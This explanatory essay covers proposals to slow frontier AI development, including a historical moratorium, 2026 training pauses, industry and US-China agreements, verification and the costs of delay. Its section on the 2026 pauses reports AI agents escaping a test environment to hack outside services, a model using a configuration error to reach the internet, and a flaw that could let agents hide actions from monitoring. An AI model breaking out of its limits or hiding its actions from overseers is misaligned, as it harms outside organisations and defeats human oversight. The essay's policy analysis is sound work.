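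The hard part is deciding what to measure. Chan and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to combine gains in efficiency and ability into one number. A company could stay under a limit on benchmark scores while its models improved at things the benchmarks miss. The limit would also have to cover models the company uses only internally, since those do the research.

Chan and colleagues list other tools, such as the ability to pause particular research jobs in a data centre and a requirement to test some systems on networks with no outside connection. They recommend preparing society with emergency plans for job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They also want citizens to have AI tools that could help them detect and contest their government's unlawful uses of AI.

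### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have paused a line of research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments needed stricter precautions, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

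As far as anyone knows, every laboratory kept to the moratorium. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, and researchers knew that a meeting the following winter would review it. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most depended on public grants, which they could have lost by breaking the moratorium. Companies also had little at stake, because Genentech, which pioneered commercial use of the technique, started only in 1976.

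Competition soon weakened compliance with the rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other teams to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified for such work. AI labs today are more like the teams in the insulin race than the laboratories of 1974, because they have a few well-funded rivals and a great deal of money at stake.

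### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also found early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the most dangerous level of cyberattack ability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the training pause that followed. Anthropic had its own incidents and reported its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

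| Pause | What led to it | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face hack and concern about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Came after its models broke into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests | Outside tests of cyberattack skills, and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
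| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |

The end date for OpenAI's largest run comes from its September post *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training restarted without internet access after the September pause. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

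These pauses were short and partial. At a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, even a complete two-week stop would forgo only about a 7% improvement, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs throughout. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers, and OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays".

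In October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

### From company pauses to agreements

In September Dario Amodei called for something longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

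1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access much like that of its own staff, so that they can check how it trains and uses its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would too. The second is legally difficult because an agreement between rivals to develop products more slowly could break competition law. Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support.

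His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

The US government has chosen voluntary supervision. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It also reports the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls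 by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these and other deadlines, none of which limits how fast the companies may improve their models.

The United States and China have also avoided the question of pace in their talks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The governments had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

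Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

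### Why one company's pause may buy little

If one lab pauses and its closest rival keeps going at the same pace, the pause can delay the most advanced AI by no more than the first lab's lead. Suppose the lab is three months ahead and stops for a year. The rival catches up after three months and then takes the lead, so the next advance arrives three months late and from a different company.

A joint pause by several labs is also limited by the best developer outside it. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If only the companies with closed models stopped, they might gain about four months. They could gain somewhat more if open-model developers depend on them, for example by training on the output of the leading models.

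A pause by one company is more useful when the danger comes from that company's own system. When OpenAI stopped its training in September, it could fix the faults that had let a model reach the internet, regardless of what Anthropic or Google did. But the pause gave parliaments and hospitals hardly any extra time to prepare.

The right remedy depends on what the competitors want. If each would slow down if the others did, they mainly need a way to check on one another. If one wants to win even when everyone else slows down, the others also need a way to make it comply. Altman and Amodei have spoken as if their companies were in the first situation. Trump's reply to Amodei's essay, that "whoever wins AI wins", fits the second. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay by the writer Alberto, quotes this reply and also a Chinese newspaper, the *Global Times*, which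 dismissed the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake the United States and its allies, so he supports limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft. These measures could lengthen the American lead and allow more time for a pause, but they also give China less reason to join an agreement.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster by staying at the front to set an example. He notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place. In his own essay, Amodei responds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

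### What inspectors would have to check

Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools before they need an agreement. Inspectors would first need to know where the advanced chips are. This is feasible for new chips, since few companies can make them. Large data centres are easy to spot from their size and power use. Chips already sold or smuggled would be harder to find.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or run AI researchers. They could compare a company's records with its power use, or rerun part of a training job to see whether they get the result the company declared. Evaluators inside the company could test its best unreleased models, and whistleblowers could use protected channels to report work the company had left out of its records.

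A limit on computing alone would weaken as software improved. If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, the largest permitted training run would achieve 16 times as much after 18 months. The agreement would have to lower the limit repeatedly or restrict research as well.

Research is harder to monitor than large training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether labs need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms. If small ones are enough, a chip shortage is less likely to stop an intelligence explosion, which makes a speed limit more important. The limit would also be harder to enforce, because a secret project would be easier to hide.

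Companies and governments would also have to protect trade and military secrets, since foreign inspectors examining a country's data centres might learn how its best models work or what its army uses them for. The accord does not include such inspections, and officials have not mentioned them when describing the US–China dialogue.

### The case against slowing down

Delay also harms people. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If medical advances from AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths.

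A year's delay could still save more lives than it lost if it made a catastrophe less likely. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by 0.04 percentage points would save slightly more than 3 million lives on average. Nobody knows precisely how many lives a delay would save or lose, and it would lower the risk only if people used the time to make AI safer. Slower AI research needn't delay medicine by the same amount, because scientists could keep using existing models and governments could speed up clinical trials and approvals.

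The economic cost of delay could also be large. If AI would raise the world's growth rate from 3% to 4%, postponing the change by a year would make world income about 1% lower in every later year than it would otherwise have been, a loss of more than $1 trillion a year at today's incomes. Supporters of slowing down reply that rapid change could also be expensive, for example if millions of people lost their jobs before they could retrain.

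Rules can also protect the companies that help write them. A large lab can afford auditors and extra computing for monitoring more easily than a start-up. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest requirements only to companies whose AI is at the frontier of AI research or above some threshold of ability, which would spare most start-ups. Limiting only the leaders' pace would also help smaller rivals catch up, but those rivals would need limits too as they approached the frontier.

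Critics also fear that slowing down would let less careful developers take the lead. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one company or country, but a weaker one to an agreement that inspectors can enforce or to a delay shorter than the careful developer's lead. To plan such a delay, though, the developer has to know how large its lead is, and rivals may keep their best models secret.

A complete stop creates another risk if chip production continues. Chan and colleagues' analysis concerns software, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Companies that stopped training for a year could then use about 3.3 times as much computing at once, which might produce a sudden jump in ability. A speed limit that continued after the pause would prevent some of that jump.

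Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government use these powers to slow every company except one it favours. Independent auditors, published rules and a law that expired unless legislators renewed it would make this harder. Regular renewal would make it easier to drop limits that proved unnecessary, but it would also give companies repeated chances to lobby against limits that were working.
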